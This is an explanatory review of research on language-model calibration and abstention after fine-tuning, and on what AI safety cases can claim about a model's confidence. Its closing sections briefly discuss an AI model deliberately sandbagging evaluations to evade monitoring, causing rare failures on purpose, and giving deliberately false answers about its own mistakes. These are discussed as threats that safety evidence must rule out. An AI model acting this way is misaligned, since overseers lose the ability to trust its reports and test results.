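*C-LoRA* (2025) compared its Bayesian adapter with an earlier one, BLoB, on six common-sense tasks with Llama 2 7B. C-LoRA had the lower ECE on nearly every task but was slightly less accurate than non-Bayesian methods. On the small Winogrande set, its ECE was 0.072 without sampling, lower than BLoB's with ten samples. Temperature scaling did not always improve C-LoRA's calibration further. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) extended the approach to models with up to 30 billion parameters. Training took about 1.2 times as long as usual, and calibration remained strong on data that differed from the training set.

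A simpler alternative is to fine-tune several copies and average their predictions. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, using three copies lowered ECE on OpenBookQA from 0.112 to 0.060 and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 88.0%, but a user has to run all three. Both kinds of averaging correct the probabilities a model assigns to answers, but these experiments did not test whether they also improve the confidence a model states in words.

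### Losing the habit of saying "I don't know"

Fine-tuning examples usually pair a question with an answer, so they do little to maintain a model's tendency to say it doesn't know. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA and found that it declined unanswerable questions much less often. They then investigated whether the model could no longer recognise such questions or still recognised them but answered anyway.

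Two results favour the second explanation. Training the fine-tuned model on when to refuse restored much of the old behaviour within 60 steps. The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activations to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, and it still worked well when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. A similar test would help settle whether developers' post-training destroys information about uncertainty or only suppresses it. However, the classifier's task was fairly easy. The test questions, from a set called FalseQA, contain false premises, such as asking about something that cannot exist. Success at recognising such questions doesn't show that a model can tell which ordinary questions it will get wrong.

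Shi and colleagues partly repaired the model by returning selected neurons to their original values. They chose neurons that were important for refusing, unimportant for the new task and had changed a lot in training. By their measure, this recovered about 33% of the lost honesty, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only slightly, from 30.7% to 30.3%.

One of the two measures, the F1 score, is a poor guide here because a model that refuses every question scores 0.67 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable. One competing method scored 0.67 on FalseQA while refusing unanswerable questions only 2 percentage points more often than answerable ones. The difference between those two refusal rates is more informative. Restoring the neurons widened it on four of the five tests, for example from 14 to 36 points for questions about non-existent concepts, but narrowed it from 23 to 18 points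 on FalseQA.

Training a model to abstain can easily make it decline questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models that other researchers had fine-tuned to abstain. The 3-billion-parameter version of one, Trust-Align, correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original model. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The original model had correctly answered 43.2% of the answerable questions that Trust-Align declined, not far below its 49.1% accuracy on all answerable questions. Which answerable questions Trust-Align declined therefore had little to do with whether it could have answered them. This looks more like a lower threshold for abstaining than a better ability to recognize what it knows.

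Measuring accuracy does not reveal these changes. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on 20 datasets and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made them more accurate but worse at abstaining. Larger models were no better at abstaining than smaller ones.

### Whether a user can predict the harm

*Confident in a Confidence Score* concludes that nothing about a model before fine-tuning predicts whether its calibration will improve or worsen. The signs of the paper's scores weaken that conclusion, and the paper reports no test of any particular predictor. Still, no other experiment here provides a reliable predictor.

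The best candidate for predicting calibration after fine-tuning is the share of training questions that the model can already answer. Users can measure this share before training by asking the model those questions, and in Wang and colleagues' constructed datasets, a higher share consistently led to a higher ECE. But the share alone does not determine calibration on ordinary datasets, where deleting known questions had inconsistent effects. A low share is also risky, because unfamiliar facts damaged Qwen3-4B's answers on TruthfulQA more than the other training material did.

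The training loss at the start of fine-tuning might indicate how much a model will forget, because Prashant and colleagues' upper bound on forgetting increases with that loss. Actual forgetting may be lower than the bound, and they did not test whether the initial loss predicts the change in calibration. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) traces abstention to individual training examples and compares deleting those examples with rewriting their responses. Such methods might eventually let users screen a dataset, but the paper's survey of earlier work describes the role of individual examples in ordinary fine-tuning as underexplored.

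A more dependable warning sign is that accuracy on held-out questions stops improving during training while confidence keeps rising. To see this, a user has to record both and hold out enough questions. With 100 questions and 85% accuracy, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 3.6 percentage points, which is small enough to detect an overconfidence gap of 15 points but not one of 3. The held-out set should also include questions from outside the task, because the damage to Qwen3-4B's stated confidence would not have shown up in a test about invented authors.

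## Whether trained calibration transfers and lasts

Some fine-tuning is meant to improve calibration. Its value depends on whether the model is also calibrated on questions unlike those in training, and whether it stays calibrated after further training. Researchers have tested the first much more thoroughly than the second.

### From one subject to another

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) introduced the idea in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*. According to *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025), that work used a single domain and gave all questions of the same type the same target confidence.

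Steyvers and colleagues set a separate confidence target for each question. They sampled ten answers and took the share that gave the most common answer as the sampled confidence. The target was how often the most common answer was right among all questions with the same sampled confidence, plus a little random noise. On MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with up to ten options, an answer that appears in eight of ten samples might be right only 35% of the time, so the model would learn to state a confidence of about 0.35. Because the model trained on its own most common answers, its accuracy hardly changed.

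They trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU-Pro, school mathematics with numeric answers (GSM8K) and trivia with short answers (TriviaQA). They then tested the models on new questions from these sets and on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini after training on all three sets.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
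|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| TriviaQA | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Medicine (not trained) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Law (not trained) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| TruthfulQA (not trained) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The first three rows overstate the benefit because the researchers filtered both the training and test questions, removing many on which all ten samples agreed, and this lowered accuracy. An ECE of 0.75 means the overconfident model answered at most a quarter of the GSM8K questions correctly, which is very low for school mathematics.

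On the untrained subjects, ranking improved every time, but ECE rose on TruthfulQA. A further experiment suggests why. When the researchers used sampled confidence itself as the target, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the trained subjects was 0.23 to 0.40. Agreement between samples was therefore enough to improve the ranking, but setting the right level of confidence required the answer key. That level depends on the dataset. Eight matching samples out of ten are weaker evidence that the answer is right on a hard ten-option question than on an easier two-option question, as in TruthfulQA, so a model that had learned to discount its agreement on MMLU-Pro could easily discount it too much on TruthfulQA.

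Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training GPT-4.1 mini on either task, stating confidence or making these comparisons, did not improve its performance on the other. Training it on both improved its stated confidences, giving an average ECE of 0.14 on the three new subjects, compared with 0.19 after training on stated confidence alone. Joint training also improved Llama's stated confidences, but made its comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone did.

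Calibration learned by reinforcement learning also transfers only in part. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with RLCR, the Brier-based reward. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.105 on mathematics tests and 0.354 on factual questions. After ordinary training on correctness, the figures were 0.339 and 0.612, so much of the benefit survived the change of subject, but the model was still badly overconfident about facts. (RLCR was also expensive here. Mathematics accuracy was 53.9%, compared with 60.2% for the ordinarily trained model when it too had to state a confidence.)

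Calibration can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with CaOPD, their distillation method that replaces the teacher's confidence with the student's own success rate. When the model was trained on tool use, its ECE on science questions fell from 0.587 to 0.358. When it was trained on science, its ECE on tool use fell only from 0.324 to 0.307, and its confidence on tool use still averaged 95%, although its accuracy was 65%.

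### Sampling from a stated distribution

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) uses "calibration" to mean a different skill, producing random outputs in the requested proportions. When asked for a random number from 1 to 10, a model with this skill gives each number a tenth of the time. It can do this without being able to predict its own errors, and a model whose confidence in its trivia answers exactly matches its accuracy could still say 7 every time.

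Researchers used two methods to train 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, to draw numbers from 24 kinds of mathematical distribution. In one, they computed the right probability for every token. Suppose the model should choose evenly among 8, 9, 10 and 11, and each digit is a token. The first token should be 8 or 9 with probability 0.25 each, and 1 with probability 0.5. After a 1, the digits 0 and 1 should each have probability 0.5. In the other, they trained the model on many numbers drawn from the distribution.

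Both methods typically cut the distance between the models' samples and the target by a factor of two to four on 12 kinds of distribution that the models had not trained on. The models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. With the first method, the share of distinct answers in 100 attempts rose from 11% to 49% for Qwen3-14B, but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

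After training with either method, nine of the 12 models scored lower on a set of five short tests of general ability, and the clearest loss was in GSM8K arithmetic. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training on short answers without reasoning made the models reason less. Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, however, improved with both methods. None of the tests compared confidence with accuracy, so the work does not show whether this training makes a model's confidence in factual answers better or worse.

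### Training on a second subject

Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing whether trained calibration lasts. They trained models on tool use and then on science questions, using either ordinary self-distillation from demonstrations (SDFT) or CaOPD for both stages. They also repeated the experiment with the order reversed. The table shows results on the subject trained second.

| | ECE, untrained | Accuracy, SDFT | ECE, SDFT | Accuracy, CaOPD | ECE, CaOPD |
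|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science second, Qwen3-8B | 0.587 | 46.2% | 0.513 | 48.6% | 0.126 |
| Science second, OLMo 3 7B | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.500 | 42.4% | 0.147 |
| Tool use second, Qwen3-8B | 0.324 | 64.7% | 0.352 | 66.2% | 0.253 |
| Tool use second, OLMo 3 7B | 0.367 | 69.1% | 0.294 | 67.6% | 0.285 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the first SDFT result as calibration forgetting, meaning that the model kept its skills but lost its calibration. However, the model was already poorly calibrated after SDFT on science alone, with an ECE of 0.486. With or without the earlier stage on tool use, ECE was about 95% of what it would have been if the model had been certain of every answer. The evidence that the model kept its skills is also weak, because the tests cover only the second subject. They show that Qwen3-8B could still learn science after tool use, reaching 46.2% accuracy compared with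 49.1% from science training alone, but they don't measure how well it still used tools.

CaOPD did much better on science, where its ECE was 0.126, lower than the 0.266 it reached without the earlier stage. But it kept recomputing the confidence targets from the model's current success rate throughout the second stage. The result therefore shows that a developer can maintain calibration by continuing to train it, but not that calibration lasts without that training. Continued training did not always help. In the last row, CaOPD had nearly the same ECE as SDFT, but the model was now underconfident instead of overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 68%.

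A direct test would train calibration in the first stage, train only for accuracy in the second, and then measure calibration on both subjects. Zhang and colleagues did not run this test. There is some reason to expect calibration to erode, because ordinary fine-tuning on new facts worsened Qwen3-4B's stated confidence on an unrelated test. Prashant and colleagues found that some methods limited this damage more than their own did, but models trained with those methods learned much less of the new task.

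### Thresholds and temperatures fitted before further training

A deployer can instead leave the model unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. *Continual Calibration* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) tested how long such a correction stays valid during repeated fine-tuning. It used conformal prediction, in which the model returns a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. With 200 labelled questions, the deployer sorts the probabilities the model gave to the right answers from highest to lowest and takes the 181st as the threshold. If that value is 0.08, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.08. The 90% guarantee applies only while the model and the kind of question stay the same.

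The researchers fine-tuned five models from the Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral families on seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, and kept the old thresholds. On average, coverage (the share of sets that contained the right answer) fell by 20.6 points, while accuracy fell by only 5.4. For Llama 3 8B on one sequence of language tasks, coverage fell from 0.92 to 0.61 and accuracy by about three points. Fine-tuning can move the probability of the right answer below the threshold without changing which answer the model ranks first.

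Their most dramatic single step is less informative, because the model had no skill to lose on the task that was tested. After Pythia 1.4B trained on classifying film reviews, its coverage on a three-way inference task fell from 0.87 to 0.34, while its accuracy hardly changed. That accuracy had been 30% from the start, no better than guessing.

The next table compares corrections for Llama 3 8B after the sequence that mixed several kinds of task.

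| | Coverage lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Old thresholds | 33.1 |
| One threshold refitted on the latest task | 12.8 |
| A temperature fitted for each task | 11.4 |
| One threshold refitted on all tasks together | 5.6 |
| A threshold refitted for each task, 200 examples | 1.8 |

Ten standard methods for preserving accuracy during repeated training still left coverage losses of 23 to 30 points, so they do not keep a threshold valid. Refitting the threshold does, and it needs few labels, as the loss was 4.8 points with 50 examples per task instead of 200. But refitting can restore coverage just by making the prediction sets larger, and Shihab and colleagues do not report how large they became. A model with chance accuracy on four-option questions can still reach 90% coverage by returning nearly all the options.

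A change of questions can invalidate a correction even if the model stays the same. In one case, a temperature fitted on open-ended questions made calibration much worse on a multiple-choice benchmark. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) treats refitting for each dataset as necessary. In *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish classifier for unsafe text, curves fitted to the classifier's scores on its original kind of text gave an F1 score of only about 0.22 on a new kind. Temperatures and thresholds fitted on 172 examples of the new text raised F1 on other examples from 0.603 to 0.699. The paper concludes that temperature scaling transfers, but the comparison mostly shows the value of having labels for the new text, and F1 measures classification, not calibration.

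### Separate predictors on a changed model

A confidence predictor that reads a model's internal activations might last longer than a threshold if it learns a general sign that the model knows the answer. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested this on pretraining checkpoints of the OLMo 3 and Marin models. They trained a LoRA to state confidence at early checkpoints, then attached it unchanged to later ones. For OLMo 3 7B on trivia, the reused LoRA had an AUROC of 0.880, close to the 0.890 of a LoRA trained on the later checkpoints.

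Most of this success can be explained by the fact that questions that are easy early in training usually stay easy. Reusing the early checkpoint's confidences, without consulting the later model, already gave an AUROC of 0.839. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one checkpoint answered correctly and another did not, where old confidences are useless. Counting ties as half, the early LoRA gave the higher confidence to the checkpoint that was right in 61% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. A LoRA trained on the later checkpoints did so in 67% to 69% of cases, and sampled confidence, which needs no training, in 63% to 68%. The early LoRA therefore does track which questions the current model can answer, but much less well than its overall AUROC suggests.

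A predictor can work well on the current model for reasons that will not hold for later versions. When the researchers trained a LoRA on correct labels at one checkpoint and random labels at the next, its ranking generally collapsed at the second checkpoint without getting worse at the first. Training on several checkpoints at once helped, as training on several subjects and tasks had in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

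Other evidence on what happens when a model changes is mixed. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), one predictor trained early in pretraining kept an AUROC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint, while a LoRA predictor fell from 0.67 to 0.56. Post-training seems to change some internal signals very little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained classifiers on the base version of Mistral 7B to tell true statements from false ones. On statements about cities, such a classifier was 95.8% accurate on the instruction-tuned version, compared with 95.9% for one trained on that version. However, judging whether a supplied statement is true is easier than predicting one's own errors.

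Ni and colleagues trained a small network on activations and graded answers from Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning. When they applied it to the model from a different stage of the same run, its ECE stayed between 0.092 and 0.119 and its AUROC between 0.869 and 0.893. It worked less consistently on models from the later stages of RLCR, perhaps because RLCR adds a written analysis of confidence and so changes the activations more.

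Such predictors transfer less well to new questions than to a new version of the model. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), predictors trained on TruthfulQA had an AUROC of 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, a test of hallucinations, so they tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Retraining on HaluEval raised the AUROC to 0.99, which shows that the information was there but the direction learned from TruthfulQA was wrong for HaluEval. Transfer also varies by family. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved predictors between three datasets and measured how far they beat always guessing the more common outcome. A Llama model's predictors kept 81% of this advantage on average, while those for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than always guessing the more common outcome.

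The network that Ni and colleagues trained on mathematics did better on factual questions than these results would suggest. One version had an average ECE of 0.103 on mathematics and 0.104 on factual questions, but its calibration varied between datasets. On one set of search-engine questions, the model was right 57% of the time, while the network's average confidence was 44%. Ranking was also worse on factual questions, where a second version's AUROC fell to 0.726 from 0.896 on mathematics, slightly below the 0.739 of sampled confidence.

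## What a safety case can claim about a model's confidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk in a particular use. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In industries such as nuclear power and rail, a company needs a regulator's approval of its safety case before it may build or operate a facility. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. Some of the arguments that developers could make depend on a model's confidence, and an argument of this kind may be sound when the developer writes it but fail after the developer next updates the model.

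### Claims, arguments and evidence

The writers of a safety case break its main claim into smaller claims that evidence can support. The main claim may be a limit on risk. In one example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million per year. A smaller claim might be that staff check the answers a model is likely to get wrong. The argument would be that the service sends staff every answer below a certain confidence, and that the rest are right often enough to use unchecked. The evidence would be the accuracy of a graded sample of the rest.

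*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises AI safety cases from the viewpoint of safety engineering. It points to a published template that supports a claim about cyberattacks with evidence but gives no argument connecting the two. A developer would make the same mistake by citing a low ECE on MMLU as evidence that a model is well calibrated on customers' questions, without explaining why those questions resemble exam questions.

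They also object that AI safety cases concentrate on whether to release a finished model. Engineers judge an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made throughout its development as well as by its test results. For a model's confidence, this would mean explaining which part of the training should make the model calibrated, such as a Brier-based reward, and which later steps might undo it. Such an explanation would strengthen a safety case but couldn't replace measurement, because trained calibration transfers too unevenly to new subjects.

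### Where calibration could matter

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that a model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it behaves well even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser judges it safe. Calibration hardly matters to the first argument but could matter to the other three.

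Sending uncertain answers to a person is a control measure. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026) lists alternatives, such as abstaining or passing the question to a larger model. The best choice depends on why the model is uncertain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that looking up more information can fill a gap in the model's knowledge but can't resolve an ambiguous question. The usual calibration measures don't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty.

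A claim that a model abstains when unsure needs its own evidence, because a good overall score can hide frequent guessing. Claude Fable 5 ranked first by net score on AA-Omniscience. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the model's release, it ranked only 15th at avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

Calibration also matters when one model judges the work of another, since a developer may accept the confident judgements automatically and have people check the rest. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models from 2025 or earlier on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses, each with one correct response. The table shows some of the results for stated confidence.

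| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.118 | 0.226 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.160 | 0.257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.180 | 0.357 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.264 | 0.369 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.393 | 0.503 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3% | 0.742 | 0.797 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were about equally accurate, but GPT-4.1 was much more overconfident. The lowest accuracies were below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the scoring presumably penalised something besides wrong choices, such as a judge changing its decision when the two responses swapped places. If so, part of the measured overconfidence comes from a scoring rule that the judges' confidence could not reflect.

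An agent carries out a task in several steps, and the model's confidence may determine whether it acts, asks the user or stops. Errors accumulate across the steps. If three steps must all be right and their errors are independent, the task succeeds 73% of the time when each step is right 90% of the time, but only 42% when each is right 75% of the time.

Calibration matters most directly when people rely on a model's report of its own reliability. Clymer and colleagues include calibration on a specified range of questions in their description of a truthful model. They also expect AIs that advise on safety to show excellent calibration in a variety of contexts, so good calibration on trivia alone would not be enough.

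### A service that accepts answers at 0.9

Suppose an insurer's model answers 10,000 customer questions a month. Staff check the 4,000 answers with the lowest confidence, and the insurer accepts the other 6,000, all of which have a confidence of 0.9. If the model is calibrated, about 600 of the accepted answers are wrong. If checking an answer costs $5 and a wrong answer costs the insurer $40, checking all 6,000 would cost $30,000 and prevent at most about $24,000 in losses, so accepting them unchecked is reasonable.

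After the developer updates the model, it still gives 6,000 answers with a confidence of 0.9, but only 75% of them are right. The 1,500 errors cost $60,000, so checking every answer would have been worthwhile. The confidence scores look the same as before, so the insurer will not notice the drop in accuracy until customers complain or someone grades a sample.

To confirm an accuracy of 0.9 to within 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the insurer needs a random sample of about

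$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{0.02^2} \approx 864$$

graded answers from the accepted group. If the safety case makes the same claim separately for customers in five languages, the insurer needs 864 answers in each, or 4,320 in all. Detecting a large drop is much cheaper. Among 100 accepted answers, the insurer should expect about 10 errors before the update and 25 after it. A small sample after every update would therefore catch a failure like this one, and the insurer could save the full test for when it needs a precise figure.

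### What the claim has to fix

A usable claim would be narrow. For example, a developer might claim that a specific version of the model, stored at 8 bits and used with the current prompt, is right on 88% to 92% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 when existing customers ask about home insurance in English. Earlier results show why each condition is needed.

| Condition | How much it can matter |
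|---|---|
| Model version | Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average in six pairs of models |
| Numerical precision | Rounding to 4 bits raised ECE by 0.150 in Qwen3-0.6B |
| Prompt | Changing only the text before the same answers moved average token confidence from 0.149 to 0.732 |
| Confidence signal | Llama 2 7B, with 85.5% accuracy on an inference task, had a token confidence of 84.9% and a stated confidence of 99.0% |
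| Task | After calibration training, GPT-4.1 mini had an ECE of 0.04 on MMLU-Pro and 0.20 on law |
| Population | GPT-4o's strongly certain answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin |

A company that rents a model can easily overlook which version it is using. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its comparison scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch. A deployer should therefore record the exact version it tested. Replacing a model with a smaller one from the same family also requires a new test. Rai and colleagues describe a replacement that is as accurate overall as the original but is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9.

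Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers state in advance which changes, such as fine-tuning, a safety case covers and which require an updated one. For a service built around an agent, *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) extends the list of changes to include code that the system itself writes and changes to prompts and tools.

### Whether every change requires a new test

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which engineers freeze after certification. Fine-tuning, retraining or access to new tools can invalidate the evidence for an AI system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when someone identifies a new risk.

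The experiments on calibration support this advice. In tests by Shihab and colleagues, repeated fine-tuning damaged the old thresholds, and a deployer who monitored only accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The study of 216 combinations offered no reliable way to predict such damage. Nobody has shown that calibration learned in training survives later training that targets only accuracy.

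Monitoring a running service catches some of these problems. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case includes a monitor for inputs unlike those the system was designed for. A similar monitor could alert the insurer to a new kind of customer question. It would not detect a change in the model's confidence on ordinary questions after an update, so the insurer would still have to grade a sample of accepted answers.

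A service may need only good discrimination. If the insurer's staff can check 4,000 answers a month, the insurer needs to know which 4,000 are most doubtful, and inflated confidence does no harm as long as the order stays the same. This decision depends on ranking, although Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration in deployment. However, the insurer can't tell from a good ranking how many errors remain among the 6,000 accepted answers. A safety case that claims a limit on the number of errors therefore needs calibration or a direct measurement of accuracy.

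Another reply is that a small change may need only a small test. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes methods for finding which parts of a safety case an update affects, so that developers can renew only the evidence for those parts. The insurer could calculate an upper limit on the damage by comparing the two versions' answers, without grading any new ones. Suppose the old and new versions answer the same 6,000 questions, both with a confidence of 0.9, and only 60 answers differ. Even if all 60 changed from right to wrong, errors would rise only from 600 to 660, and accuracy would still be 0.89. The damaging update in the example would have failed this comparison, because a drop in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.75 requires at least 900 changed answers.

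This method works only if the model's answers vary little between runs and customers keep asking similar questions. It is also of little use when many answers change but about as many become right as become wrong. The highest rate of change in the quantization experiments by Dutta and colleagues was 13.6%. At that rate, 816 of the insurer's answers would change, and the upper limit on errors would be 1,416. The insurer would then have to grade a sample of the changed answers.

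Some regulation also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. The EU's AI Act will require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A company that makes such a change to another company's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

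In the United States, a medical device maker can ask the Food and Drug Administration to authorise a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes future changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they carry. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Under either system, a company that relies on a model's confidence could include a calibration test in its plan and specify which result would stop an update.

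### Rare disasters and honest intent

Calibration doesn't measure how serious errors are. The 600 errors the insurer expects might all be trivial, or a few might be instructions to customers in an emergency to wait for approval before going to hospital, and ECE would be the same in both cases.

Tests of average accuracy are also too small to find rare errors. Suppose one accepted answer in 10,000 is dangerous. A sample of 864 answers has only an 8% chance of including a dangerous one, while a month of 6,000 accepted answers has a 45% chance. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer would have to grade about 30,000 answers and find none dangerous. Clymer and colleagues call rare catastrophic failures black swans and expect some to appear only in deployment, because a model handles many more inputs there than in testing.

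A model might also cause rare failures deliberately. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that frontier models can take actions at very low probabilities and that standard calibration measures will not detect this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of this ability, among others that could help a model evade safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues propose handling isolated failures with redundancy, so that several models would all have to fail before serious harm occurred. Calibration cannot show whether the models would fail together. Suppose two calibrated models check the same 6,000 claims with a confidence of 0.9, and each is wrong on 600 of them. Both will be wrong on roughly 60 claims if their errors are independent, but on all 600 if they make the same mistakes. A developer has to measure this overlap separately, and models with similar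 training data may share many errors.

Calibration doesn't demonstrate honesty either. Suppose the insurer's model deliberately gives false answers to all 20 questions about its own past mistakes and makes 580 honest errors elsewhere. It is just as well calibrated over the 6,000 answers as a model that makes 600 honest errors. Clymer and colleagues therefore also require that a truthful model's errors not be systematically subversive or dangerous. Poor calibration is not a sign of bad intent, since ordinary training can produce it.

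A model that recognises a test could also behave differently in use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught. This doesn't show that the model tends to do so in ordinary use, but a model with that ability could report its confidence carefully during a test and misleadingly afterwards. A safety case that relies on the model's honesty therefore needs evidence other than its test answers.

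### What developers publish

Developers' documents contain little evidence for a calibration claim. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results for nine releases, including six open-weight ones (DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3). The documents for all nine report results on dozens of other benchmarks. The researchers describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey.

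Anthropic's newer system card, from September 2026, has sections on factual hallucinations and on honesty under pressure, but none on calibration. It does report that, on factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. These results would help a deployer who wants the model to decline doubtful questions, but they don't show how often the model is right when it claims to be 90% sure.

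Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark result include a calibration score, which would take little extra work because most benchmarks already grade each answer as right or wrong. These scores would help a company choose a model, but they could not replace the insurer's 864 graded answers, because the developer would have measured calibration with different questions and prompts, and perhaps on a different version of the model.
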